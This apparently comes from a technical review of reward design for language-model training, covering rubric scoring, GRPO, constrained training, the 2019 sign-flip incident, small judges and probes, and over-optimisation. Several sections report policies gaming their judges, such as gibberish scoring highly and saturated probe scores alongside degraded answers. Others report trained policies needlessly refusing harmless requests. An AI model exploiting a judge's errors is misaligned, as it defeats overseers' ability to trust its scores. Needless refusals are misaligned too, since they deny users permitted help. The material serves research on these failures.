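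*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) scores each criterion from 0 to 1 and makes some criteria conditions for getting any reward. The reward is zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more are only partly satisfied. Otherwise, the reward is the weighted sum of the scores. *RUBAS* (2026) trains agents to use tools safely, and its reward is a weighted average over several dimensions, such as tool use. When an agent breaks a strict criterion, only the dimension containing that criterion gets a penalty score. *MetaRubric* (2026) clips the normalised sum, then applies a cap and a quality multiplier to the response as a whole.

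Strict conditions make the reward depend more on the judge's accuracy. If a judge is right 95% of the time on each criterion and its errors are independent, a response that meets five essential criteria will pass all five checks only 77% of the time. The other 23% of the time, it loses the entire reward because of at least one false verdict.

A reward can also use severity in place of a yes-or-no condition. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward that penalised unsafe content in proportion to its seriousness and gave credit for indirect help, such as suggesting a safer alternative to what the user asked for. Compared with o3, an earlier model trained to refuse, GPT-5 was safer on requests with both harmless and harmful uses, and its remaining failures were less severe.

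Criteria with equal weights can affect the combined reward unequally. Suppose a judge outputs a probability of 0.9 when one criterion is met and 0.1 when it isn't, but 0.6 and 0.4 for another criterion. It judges both correctly, yet meeting the first raises the reward by 0.8 and meeting the second raises it by only 0.2. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows this effect and proposes clipping each score before adding it. This matters for small judges whose probabilities are used as scores, since they may be much more confident about some criteria than others.

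Leaving out a criterion also changes the result. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models on the sum of four scores from GPT-4o, each with a default weight of 1. The scores covered whether the model's reasoning assessed the request's safety, whether any of the model's text was harmful, whether the reasoning and the answer agreed, and whether the answer was useful. For a 7-billion-parameter policy, removing the score for harmful text lowered the safety result on one set of adversarial prompts from 98.4% to 66.4%. Removing the score for safety reasoning instead lowered it from 98.4% to 89.6%.

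All four of those scores applied to harmful requests. A policy trained with them wrongly refused 47.7% of harmless requests on average across three tests. When Sun and colleagues added harmless requests with a matching set of scores for answering them, that rate fell to 22.3%, and average safety fell from 99.0% to 96.1%. Reweighting the original scores could not have had the same effect, because none of them measured needless refusal.

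### Scoring each response against its group

Many recent training runs use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which makes the differences between rewards matter more than their size. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt. Each response then gets an advantage, a number that determines how strongly training makes it more or less likely:

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

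If four responses get rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The first response has an advantage of 1.73 and the others have −0.58 each. If all four get 0.7, every advantage is zero, so the scores don't change the policy. (Programs usually add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) This happens whether 0.7 stands for excellent responses or poor ones. A separate KL penalty may still pull the policy back towards the reference model, but the judge has no influence on that step.

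PPO, the algorithm that OpenAI used in 2019 and for Rule Based Rewards, doesn't have this weakness. It trains another network to predict the reward and compares each response's reward with the prediction, so four equal scores can still be higher or lower than expected. GRPO is popular partly because it doesn't need that extra network.

Equal rewards are common when a judge is lenient or a prompt is easy, and they also arise when strict conditions set every response in a group to zero. Sun and colleagues therefore discarded prompts that their policy already handled well and concentrated on moderately difficult ones. The total reward then stabilized, which it never did when a policy was trained on randomly chosen prompts.

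Nearly equal rewards cause the opposite problem. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small gaps, so rewards of 0.81, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.80 produce exactly the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0. If the gap is just noise in the judge's scores, the policy learns from it as strongly as from a real difference.

Adding several scores before this calculation loses information. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, consider two responses and two yes-or-no rewards. If one response meets neither requirement and the other meets one, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the second response meets both instead, the advantages are the same, even though the gap between the total scores is twice as large. They instead standardise each reward separately within the group and then add the results, which gives −1.41 and 1.41 in the second case.

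They also present the method as a way to learn from groups in which every total is equal. It can separate equal totals when there are three or more rewards, and it then favours responses that meet requirements few others in the group met. Their example has only two requirements. Two responses meet only the first, and a third meets only the second. If the weights are equal, the two standardised rewards in their formula cancel exactly, so the advantages are still zero.

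Standardising the rewards separately produced modest gains when Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the right format. Over five runs, average accuracy rose from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. Without the division by the standard deviation, correct formatting was 0%. Programs computed all of these rewards, so the experiments don't show how well the method works when a judge makes mistakes.

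A second set of experiments tested whether the reward weights control what a model prioritizes. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers and responses of no more than 4,000 tokens. Keeping a response short is much easier than solving the problem. Halving the weight on length changed the share of overlong responses on hard competition problems by less than two percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect.

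Making the length reward conditional worked better. When only correct responses could earn it, accuracy on those problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7% with separate standardising, though the share of overlong responses also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. For stated values, the equivalent would be to reward a refusal's tone only if the refusal is also safe. If developers rely on weights alone, the policy may improve on the easy criteria but do poorly on the ones they care about most.

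### Setting limits instead of weights

Developers often know what failure rate they would accept but not what weight would achieve it. Constrained training lets them specify that rate directly. *Safety as a Budget* (2026) sets out the standard form for models that read text and images, which is to maximise helpfulness while keeping the average rate of harm below one limit and the average rate of refusal below another. Each limit has a multiplier, a penalty weight that rises while the policy is over the limit and falls when it is under. The 2019 rule for β works in much the same way, but with a target for the KL divergence instead of a limit on harm.

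To enforce a limit of 5%, the judge's average score has to match the true rate of harm, whereas ranking responses to the same prompt only requires it to score the better one higher. A judge that ranks responses perfectly but scores everything too low would let the policy exceed the limit without the multiplier rising.

Constraints can also fail when combined with GRPO. In *Safety as a Budget*, the multiplier on harm rose to between 3.2 and 4.7 but had no effect on the policy. The budget did not lower harm, which was 10.2% against 8.9% over three runs. The cause was GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards. If the responses to a prompt differ only in harm, a penalty five times as large also makes the standard deviation five times as large, so the advantages stay the same.

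*SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robot controllers, avoids this by standardising the task reward and the safety cost separately and applying the multiplier afterwards, so the multiplier still changes the balance between them. Sun and colleagues instead adjust the parameter updates, removing only the part of the safety update that would worsen the model's reasoning. Without this step, their 7-billion-parameter policy scored 90.6% on a mathematics test instead of 93.1%.

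### The sign error of 2019

Ziegler and colleagues report that in one of OpenAI's 2019 runs, a bug introduced while reorganising the code "flipped the sign of the reward". The bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the policy learned to write what the judge scored lowest while staying close to natural language. Reversing the reward alone would usually have led to gibberish. Instead, the policy soon produced only sexually explicit text, even when the prompt was innocent.

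A small example shows why one reversal leads to gibberish and two lead to explicit text. It uses a β of 0.1 and three texts with invented scores and log-ratios. The cheerful text has a judge's score of 1 and a log-ratio of 2, so its correct reward is 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8.

| Text | Judge's score r | Log-ratio | Correct reward | Whole reward negated | Negated, with the penalty also reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
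| Cheerful | 1 | 2 | **0.8** | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| Explicit | −3 | 5 | −3.5 | 3.5 | **2.5** |
| Gibberish | −1 | 60 | −7.0 | **7.0** | −5.0 |

The correct reward is highest for the cheerful text. Negating the whole reward turns the penalty into a bonus for text that the reference model would hardly ever write, so gibberish wins. The rule for adjusting β would have made this worse, since β rises as the policy moves away, and so would the bonus. If the code also reverses the penalty, its two reversals cancel and the penalty works as intended. Only the judge's score remains reversed:

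$$R_{\mathrm{bug}} = -r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

The optimal policy is then proportional to ρe^(−r/β). It is fluent because ρ is fluent, and it favours the texts the judge scores lowest.

This reading is inferred from the paper's short description, because OpenAI has not published the faulty code. In Writer's similar account, the same inverted code affects both the Coherence Coach and the Megacoach. The deleted minus sign in the script is a guess, which Writer calls "plausible" while noting that OpenAI never revealed the exact details.

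The policy settled on sexual content because raters in the happiness task were told never to choose explicit or offensive text, even if it was cheerful. A sad continuation could still be chosen over three sadder ones, but an explicit one was supposed to lose every time. The judge therefore learned to score such text very low, and the bug turned the lowest scores into the highest rewards.

Writer adds a feedback loop in which raters kept marking the explicit responses down, the judge learned from their ratings, and the reversed reward pushed the policy further. This is possible because OpenAI retrained judges on fresh labels in some runs, but the paper doesn't describe such a loop. It would work most simply if raters scored each response, as they did in an early version of the experiments. If they only picked the best of four responses and all four were explicit, the judge would not learn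 from their choice that the whole group was bad.

The judge seems to have worked properly, although the incident is sometimes told as a story about a gullible judge. Its scores must have separated the text that raters had to reject from the rest, because the policy moved so consistently towards that text. The fault was in how the program used the scores. The incident is therefore not evidence that judges misread values, that small judges are unreliable or that policies learn to exploit them. The gibberish in the sentiment classifier case is much better evidence of exploitation, because that policy earned a high score from a correctly coded reward.

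The sign error shows that a judge good enough to train a policy towards a set of values can also train it away from them, and that the KL penalty protects fluency but not values. The paper describes the error in one paragraph, without scores or sample texts, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how accurate the judge was or how far the policy moved.

The researchers were asleep during training, so the run finished before they found the problem. Ziegler and colleagues suggest a safeguard modelled on Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on an assembly line stop production. Any rater who saw something badly wrong could halt training. This would help only if people read responses during the run, and there may be no such raters when the judge is frozen and another model supplied its labels.

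A test before training can catch a sign error without anyone having to monitor the run. Before training any policy with their total reward, Mu and colleagues tested it on held-out responses and counted how often it ranked a flawed response above the ideal one. A reversed sign would have put almost every pair in the wrong order, provided that the test used the same reward code as the training run.

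## How small can the judge be?

A judge can be much smaller than the policy it trains. In 2022, OpenAI used a judge with 6 billion parameters to train a policy with 175 billion, and in 2026 a judge with 1.7 billion parameters trained a policy with 4 billion. The lower limit depends on what the judge has to check and how developers get its verdict. The most encouraging results for very small judges come from science questions, and there is less evidence on how well they assess written values.

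### Why developers want a small judge

Judging takes a lot of computation even in a small experiment. In one training run by Xie and colleagues, the policy wrote 25,600 answers to science questions, and the judge checked each answer against seven or eight criteria, for a total of about 190,000 verdicts. An 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts needed 25 hours of judging time.

Developers can pay for a commercial model instead, but then they depend on the company that runs it. *QUBRIC* (2026), which studies training with lists of criteria, used Claude Sonnet 4 to grade its main results. That model has since gone out of service, and the paper's later analyses use Sonnet 4.6. A small judge on the developers' own machines stays the same for as long as they keep the file.

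Memory was a concern for InstructGPT, OpenAI's family of instruction-following models built from GPT-3. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used the same 6-billion-parameter judge to train policies with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Their algorithm, PPO, also uses a reference model as large as the policy and a network that predicts the reward, which started as a copy of the judge. For the largest policy, the four networks had 362 billion parameters in total. A 175-billion-parameter judge would have raised the total to 700 billion.

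An appendix to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* also reports that 175-billion-parameter judges might predict raters' choices better, but their training was less stable. This made them a poor starting point for the network that predicts the reward. In preliminary experiments, 6-billion-parameter judges trained reliably and led to "equally strong" policies. Using one judge for every policy also made it easier to compare policies of different sizes.

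Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to GPT-3's 85% of the time, so a judge can improve a policy 29 times its size. The InstructGPT paper gives no scores for policies trained with a larger judge, so it's hard to tell how much better the policy would have been with one. The judge had also learned mostly about helpfulness, because the labelling instructions for its training data put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness.

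### Small graders and rules about behaviour

Mu and colleagues at OpenAI tested graders of four sizes on written rules in their work on Rule Based Rewards. They describe size by training compute instead of parameters. The largest grader was the GPT-4-sized one from their main experiments, and the others took about 0.5%, 0.1% and 0.001% as much compute to train. Each grader answered "yes" or "no" to propositions about the 518 labelled responses.

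| Grader | Accuracy, all propositions | Accuracy on judgmental language | Ranking errors, safe requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 43.8% | 77.2% | 32.7% |
| Small | 68.1% | 87.3% | 17.3% |
| Medium | 74.8% | 87.2% | 5.4% |
| Large | 93.6% | 91.2% | 1.5% |

The last column shows how often a flawed response received a higher total reward than the ideal one in cases where the policy should have helped the user.

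An accuracy of 44% on yes-or-no questions is worse than guessing, and the reason may be that the smallest graders gave a fixed answer regardless of the response. The extra-small grader was right 5.6% of the time about whether a response declined the request, and the small grader was right 94.4% of the time. The two graders' accuracies add up to within two points of 100% for 13 of the 21 propositions, including this one, as they would if one grader always said "yes" and the other always said "no".

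When a fault is rare, a grader can score high accuracy even if it seldom detects the fault. If 13% of the labelled responses contained judgmental language, a grader that always answered "no" would be right 87% of the time, which is almost exactly what the small and medium graders scored. They may therefore have very little ability to recognise a lecture, despite their apparently good results on this proposition, the closest to "do not lecture the user when refusing".

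The small grader was still somewhat useful in the reward. When the policy should have refused briefly, the total reward ranked a flawed response above the ideal one in only 0.9% of comparisons. The reward uses the grader's probabilities, which can be higher for a judgmental response than for a plain one even if the grader answers "no" to both. The fitted weights can use that difference.

Mu and colleagues also trained a medium-sized policy with each grader. The policy's safety stayed about the same whatever the grader's size, but smaller graders made it refuse more safe requests. Its refusal style was good with the smallest and largest graders and worse with those in between. The researchers suggest that the smallest graders mainly encouraged refusing, so the policy learned to refuse well.

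### A judge with 1.7 billion parameters

Mu and colleagues read their graders' verdicts from the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Xie and colleagues found that this method can greatly underrate a small model. They compared the method with written verdicts and with probes, which predict the verdict from the model's internal activations.

Their science test had 300 questions with two answers each, for a total of 4,518 decisions about whether an answer met a criterion. GPT-4o supplied the reference verdicts. The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which is low for a judge that always gives the same answer. An F1 score combines the share of a judge's flagged cases that are right with the share of true cases it finds. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". If answers meet 60% of the criteria, a judge that always says "met" has an accuracy of 60% but a macro-F1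 of 0.375.

The table gives macro-F1 for Qwen3 models of four sizes, before any further training of the language model itself. The last column shows how well a policy did after training with the probe as its judge.

| Judge's parameters | Written verdict | Yes/no probabilities | Probe | Policy trained with the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 | 0.643 |
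| 4 billion | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8 billion | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 | 0.506 |

A probe on the smallest model, which has 1.7 billion parameters, was more accurate than the written verdicts of a model 13 times its size. When the small model wrote its own verdicts, it wrongly accepted an answer in 33.7% of all decisions, compared with 6.7% for the probe. The probe wrongly rejected answers more often, in 9.0% of decisions compared with 4.2%.

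Further training can narrow the gap. After the researchers trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model on GPT-4o's verdicts, the score for its written verdicts rose to 0.708 on the science test, still well below the probe's. On a second test, with everyday prompts and exactly six criteria each, the same kind of training raised the accuracy of its written verdicts from 51.8% to 90.2%, above the probe's 87.5%. Probes need much less training, but they are not always the most accurate choice for a small judge.

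For the reinforcement learning test, Xie and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter base model on 1,600 science questions, changing only the judge between runs. GPT-4o scored each policy on 100 other questions. The untrained policy scored 0.232. Training with the 1.7-billion-parameter probe raised the score to 0.643, while training with an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote its verdicts raised it to 0.594.

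In a blind comparison, the researchers also preferred the probe-trained policy's answers on 72 of 100 questions and the untrained policy's on 6, and called the rest ties or were unsure. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, accuracy rose from 33.5% to 38.8%. This smaller gain suggests that much of the improvement was in how the policy answered rather than in how much science it could do. In one example, the untrained policy only repeated definitions, while the trained one solved the problem.

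The 8-billion-parameter judge took 10.7 times as much judging time as the probe, although it had only 4.7 times as many parameters. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the larger judge having to write an answer. When both judges scored the same 50 responses, the probe took 0.08 seconds per criterion and the larger judge took 1.28. Using the probe shortened the whole training run by a much smaller factor, from 11 hours 12 minutes to 8 hours 52 minutes, because judging calls ran in parallel and the policy still had to write its responses and update its parameters.

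The two judges differ in both size and how they give a verdict. The comparison shows that a small probe can compete with a larger judge that writes its verdicts, but it can't show that a small model is better than a large one. Each result also comes from a single training run. The 95% intervals (0.573 to 0.708 for the small probe and 0.523 to 0.662 for the larger judge) reflect only the choice of test questions, so a second run could reverse the order. The difference in judging time is far too large to be due to chance.

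### Why did the larger probes train worse policies?

The 4- and 8-billion-parameter probes were slightly more accurate than the 1.7-billion-parameter one, but the policies trained with them scored lower. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave scores so close to the maximum that the policies could learn little from them.

Each judge scored eight groups of four responses, taken from the point in training where the policies were compared. The 8-billion-parameter probe gave every response more than 0.95. Its average score was 1.000, and the standard deviation within a group averaged 0.0005. The 1.7-billion-parameter probe gave an average score of 0.911, with a standard deviation of 0.032.

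Scores this close together provide little information, and they can also do harm because GRPO, the training algorithm, magnifies small gaps within a group. If the tiny differences between the 8-billion-parameter probe's scores were mostly noise, GRPO was training the policy mostly on noise.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) gives some support to the general idea. One experiment used a perfectly accurate reward, with the gaps between responses made smaller but their order unchanged. A 2.8-billion-parameter policy trained on this reward did worse than policies trained with less accurate reward models. The result doesn't transfer directly to GRPO, though, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels any uniform shrinking of the gaps.

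The saturated scores could also be a result of the problem rather than its cause. Xie and colleagues measured them late in training, on responses from the policy trained with each probe. If a policy has learned to get high scores from its judge without answering well, its scores will all be high. GPT-4o gave the policy trained with the 8-billion-parameter probe a score of only 0.506. One of that policy's answers, which scored zero, was full of repeated fragments of chat formatting.

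Saturation doesn't explain the other results either. The judge that wrote its verdicts had the most varied scores, with a standard deviation of 0.102, but didn't train the best policy. The researchers report no such figures for the 4-billion-parameter probe. Each judge was used in only one run, so some of the differences between 0.588, 0.594 and 0.643 may also be due to chance. The gap between the 1.7- and 8-billion-parameter probes is the most convincing, since their intervals barely overlap.

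### Which measurements predict good training?

If accuracy on fixed responses doesn't reliably identify the best judge, developers need to know what else to measure. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) changed how a judge gave its verdicts and measured the quality of both the verdicts and the resulting policies. They trained policies of 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters on medical and science questions, using judges of 3 and 20 billion parameters. A much larger model graded the policies.

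In one experiment, the judge either marked each criterion true or false or rated it from 0 to 10. With the 20-billion-parameter judge, ratings were less accurate in all four settings, but training on them produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. Ratings also led to fewer ties between responses. True-or-false marking gives a response that barely meets a criterion the same credit as one that meets it fully.

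Counting ties isn't enough to choose a judge. Ratings also reduced ties with the 3-billion-parameter judge, but they produced the better policy in only three of eight comparisons. A small judge may separate responses more finely without putting them in the right order. Ratings were usually more consistent than true-or-false verdicts when the researchers asked the same question several times, but a judge can consistently make the same mistake.

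In other comparisons, less accurate judging usually also led to worse policies. Checking all the criteria in one pass, instead of separately, made the judge less accurate in seven of eight settings and gave the better policy in only six of 16 comparisons. The 3-billion-parameter judge became more lenient, especially on criteria in the early and middle parts of the list, while the 20-billion-parameter judge changed much less. Small judges therefore seem to need a separate check for each criterion, which uses up some of the computation they save.

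Having the judge give its verdict before explaining it produced the best policy in 12 of 16 settings, compared with explaining first or not explaining at all. Zhang and colleagues suggest that explaining first can lead a weak judge to a wrong verdict. But a model writes from left to right, so an explanation that comes after the verdict can't change it. The advantage over a verdict with no explanation must therefore come from the wording of the instructions or from chance. If it comes from the wording, developers could keep the instructions and stop the judge after the verdict, so that it generates much less text.

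*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found a larger mismatch between accuracy and usefulness in creative writing. Its judges compared two stories and named the better one, either immediately or after writing out their reasoning. Judges that reasoned first were more accurate at every size. But judges that answered immediately trained the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons, as measured by a 32-billion-parameter judge. The gap between the policies at their best averaged 126 Elo points, which would mean winning about 67% of direct comparisons.

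A copy of one judge, saved during the judge's own training, was 79.2% accurate on fixed examples. It trained a better policy than the final version, which was 82.3% accurate. As with the probes, a small gain in accuracy made the judge a worse source of reward.

The reference judge was a model that answered immediately, so it may have favoured policies trained by similar judges. Raychev and colleagues had another model compare 80 pairs of stories, and it preferred the policies trained by judges that answered immediately in 42 of them. That is close to an even split, so the mismatch may be smaller than the Elo scores suggest.

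A test on fixed responses can rule out a judge that always says "yes", and a check for ties can show whether a judge distinguishes between responses to the same prompt. To choose between judges that pass both, developers would still have to train a policy briefly with each and have a different judge or people compare the results.

### Do larger judges train better policies?

Raychev and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and found that larger judges helped, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. With judges that answered immediately, the policy's best score rose from 1488 with a 4-billion-parameter judge to 1549 with 8 billion and 1719 with 14 billion.

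*RANGER* (2026), which trained an agent to find information by following paths through a graph, found a minimum useful size for the judge. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, the agent did worse than a baseline method. A 24-billion-parameter judge gave much better results, and a 128-billion-parameter judge was only slightly better than that. The smallest judge gave the highest scores and the largest was the strictest. *QUBRIC* also found that three judges at the upper end of the size range, including Claude Sonnet and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, trained policies of similar quality.

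Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that a judge's instructions can matter as much as its size. When the judges explained their reasoning before giving a verdict, the 20-billion-parameter judge trained a better policy than the 3-billion-parameter one in seven of eight comparisons. When both gave the verdict first, the smaller judge trained the better policy in four comparisons, the larger did in three, and they tied in one. Most of these differences were small. A developer with a weak small judge could try rewording its instructions before paying for a larger one.

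Most of these experiments used policies smaller than their judges. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor used a judge about 16 times the size of their policy and acknowledge that much of the benefit may have come from a strong judge teaching a weak policy. Small judges are most attractive in the opposite case, when the policy is large and expensive.

A few studies have used a judge smaller than the policy it trained. InstructGPT's largest policy was 29 times the size of its judge. Xie and colleagues' smallest probe, on a 0.6-billion-parameter model, raised the score of a policy nearly seven times that size from 0.232 to 0.562. In Raychev and colleagues' tests, the highest score came from an 8-billion-parameter policy with a 4-billion-parameter judge. But when that judge reasoned before answering, the same policy peaked less than a third of the way through training and then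 got worse.

A judge doesn't always need to match the policy's abilities. It can recognise a rude refusal without being able to answer the question the policy refused. But to reward honesty about a difficult proof, a judge has to detect when the proof is wrong, and a model much weaker than the policy may not be able to. The smallest acceptable judge could therefore differ from one value to another, even for the same policy.

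### From science criteria to written values

Many science criteria concern whether a particular step or fact appears in an answer. In one of Xie and colleagues' examples, the answer must convert a gas's most probable velocity to its average velocity. Other criteria, such as whether a refusal lectures the user, depend on the answer's tone and on what the user asked for. A probe that works well for the first kind of criterion may not work for the second.

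The probe lost accuracy even when the new material was fairly similar. Its macro-F1 fell from 0.835 to 0.741 on a larger set that included answers from two other families of language models. In a separate test, a probe trained on science criteria scored 0.718 on medical ones, compared with 0.782 for one trained on medical criteria. Both probes scored well enough to be useful without new labels, but values differ more from science than medicine does. Xie and colleagues warn that dialogue and safety-critical uses may need new labels and tests.

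Their test with everyday prompts is closer to written values, since four of the six criteria for each prompt cover softer qualities such as clear organisation. But the headline accuracy gives each strict requirement three times the weight of a soft one, so the two strict requirements make up 60% of the score. GPT-4o's labels were also least reliable on the soft qualities. A small judge could therefore score well on this test and still be poor at judging the soft qualities, which most resemble values.

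Even OpenAI's largest grader was less accurate on some kinds of behaviour than others. Its accuracy was above 99% for threats and insults, 91% for judgmental language, 88% for whether a response gently encouraged the user to seek help, and 83% for whether a response fully complied with the request. Values that describe obvious faults are probably safer to give to a small judge than values that involve degree or tact.

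There are reasons to be optimistic too. The 2020 classifier that learned from a children's comic strip was far smaller than today's large judges, yet it usually matched people's views on social norms. Xie and colleagues' result also suggests that OpenAI's small graders might have failed because their "yes" and "no" answers didn't express useful information the models contained. Mu and colleagues have released code and example data, so researchers could test probes on similar propositions.

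It is also unclear how well small judges handle long text. Xie and colleagues limited responses to 1,536 tokens, and Raychev and colleagues used short stories with a planned limit of 2,048. In a long conversation, a model might break a value in just one sentence among thousands of words. A larger judge alone may not solve this, since one of the large judges in *QUBRIC* rewarded longer responses so much that more of the policy's answers reached the length limit.

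For "do not lecture the user when refusing", developers could collect a few hundred refusals, label which ones lecture, and train probes on models of several sizes. The labels for Xie and colleagues' training judge cost less than three dollars, and in their science test a probe trained on 100 questions reached a macro-F1 of 0.805, compared with 0.834 for 1,000. People would have to check a sample of the labels, because the larger model producing them may not classify lectures as the developers would. The trial training runs would cost more than the labels, since each takes about nine hours on Xie and colleagues' hardware.

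## What happens when a model is trained hard against a weak judge?

The policy usually gets better at first, but with enough training it can get worse while the judge's scores keep rising, because it is learning to exploit the judge's mistakes. Researchers call this over-optimisation. Detecting it requires comparing the training judge's score (the proxy score) with the score from a stronger judge used only for checking (the gold score).

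### Why a high score selects for errors

Suppose a judge's score is a response's true quality plus an error, and the judge overrates responses as often as it underrates them. The errors cancel out over all responses, but not among the highest-scoring ones, most of which are somewhat overrated because a positive error helps a response reach the top. Training makes the policy more likely to write whatever scored highest, so it reinforces the errors along with the quality.

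Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the simplest case, in which quality q and error e are independent, both follow bell curves, and the errors average zero. A response with score r then has an expected quality of

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid r] = \bar{q} + (r - \bar{q})\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

where q̄ is the average quality. If quality and error have the same variance, a response that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better. If the error's variance is three times as large, the response is only half a point better.

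Errors like these make scores overstate an improvement, but they can't turn it into a decline, because in the formula a higher score always means higher expected quality. The gold score falls only if the judge's errors get worse as the policy changes. This happens, for example, when a judge that learned to reward length in short summaries has to score much longer ones. Gao and colleagues expect this kind of error to cause most of the decline.

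One example uses the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A policy wrote many answers, and a small judge with 12 million parameters picked the one it scored highest. Another model, the gold judge, scored the answers for comparison, though its scores can also be wrong. From 10 answers, the small judge picked "A sponge". From 100, it picked a description of a tornado, which it scored almost four times as high as the sponge and which the gold judge scored far lower. More answers gave the small judge more chances to pick one that it overrated. From 30,000, it picked an answer about a pothole, which the gold judge also scored above the sponge.

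### The rise and fall of the gold score

Measuring over-optimisation takes so many verdicts that using human raters would be too expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced them with a gold judge, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. It compared 100,000 pairs of responses and always picked the response it scored higher. The researchers trained proxy judges of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing.

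They then optimised against each proxy using both reinforcement learning, without a KL penalty, and best-of-n sampling, in which the policy generates n responses and the proxy picks the best. Best-of-n sampling changes no parameters, but it shifts the distribution of responses, whose KL divergence from the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 1,000, this is 5.9 nats.

With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell. These formulas fit the curves well:

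$$\text{gain}_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad \text{gain}_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The gain is the rise in gold score over the starting policy, and d is the square root of the KL divergence. In best-of-n sampling, a sets how quickly the gain grows at first, and b sets how quickly the judge's errors reduce it. The paper calls these coefficients α and β, but its β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. The table applies the best-of-n formula with invented coefficients, a = 1 and b = 0.25.

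| d | KL divergence in nats | Responses to pick from | a × d | b × d² | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 150 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 3 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The gain peaks at d = 2 and falls to zero at d = 4. In this example, picking the best of 22,000 responses is no better than picking the best of six. The decline doesn't show up in the proxy score, which kept rising roughly in proportion to d in the real experiments.

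The curve for reinforcement learning falls more gently than the curve for best-of-n sampling, and the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak instead of twice. Reinforcement learning also requires a much larger KL divergence to achieve the same gain, so equal KL divergence doesn't mean equal optimisation across the two methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

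The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less certain. It can't be right for very small distances, where its slope is infinite, but the researchers kept it because the alternatives fit or extrapolated worse.

### What a larger judge and more labels buy

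Larger judges led to higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. In reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same a for every judge, while b fell steadily as the judge grew. A small judge may therefore be nearly as useful as a large one early in training but become misleading sooner. In the best-of-n formula with a = 1, halving b from 0.25 to 0.125 moves the peak from d = 2 to d = 4 and doubles the maximum gain.

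A larger policy didn't exploit the judge any faster. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This is encouraging for developers who want to train a large policy with a small judge. But the experiment covered only two sizes, and both policies were far weaker than current models.

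At any given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was the same with or without the KL penalty, which is often described as protection against exploitation. The penalty only kept the policy from moving as far, and ending training early could have done the same. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Judges of every size did little better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 labelled comparisons. Repeating the same labels barely helped. A judge that guesses has a loss of 0.693. The loss was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four passes, but 0.655 after one pass over 8,000 different comparisons. This threshold may not apply to probes, which have worked with far fewer labels.

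Gao and colleagues found no tidy formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, every possible response has its own quality, drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation s. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the judge learns nothing about any others. If a fraction p of all responses suit a given prompt, the policy can at best pick the top one of about 2pM. It also has a budget of K nats for moving away from the reference model, which limits how selective it can be. Together, these limits give

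$$\text{gain} \le s\sqrt{2\min\big(K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\big)}$$

With a budget of 2 nats, the gain is at most two standard deviations, however many labeled comparisons the judge learned from. With a large budget, the number of comparisons, M, limits the gain, which grows roughly with the square root of log M. Raising M from 600 to 300,000, a 500-fold increase, raises that square root only from 2.53 to 3.55, or 40%. Another 40% increase would take about 60 billion comparisons.

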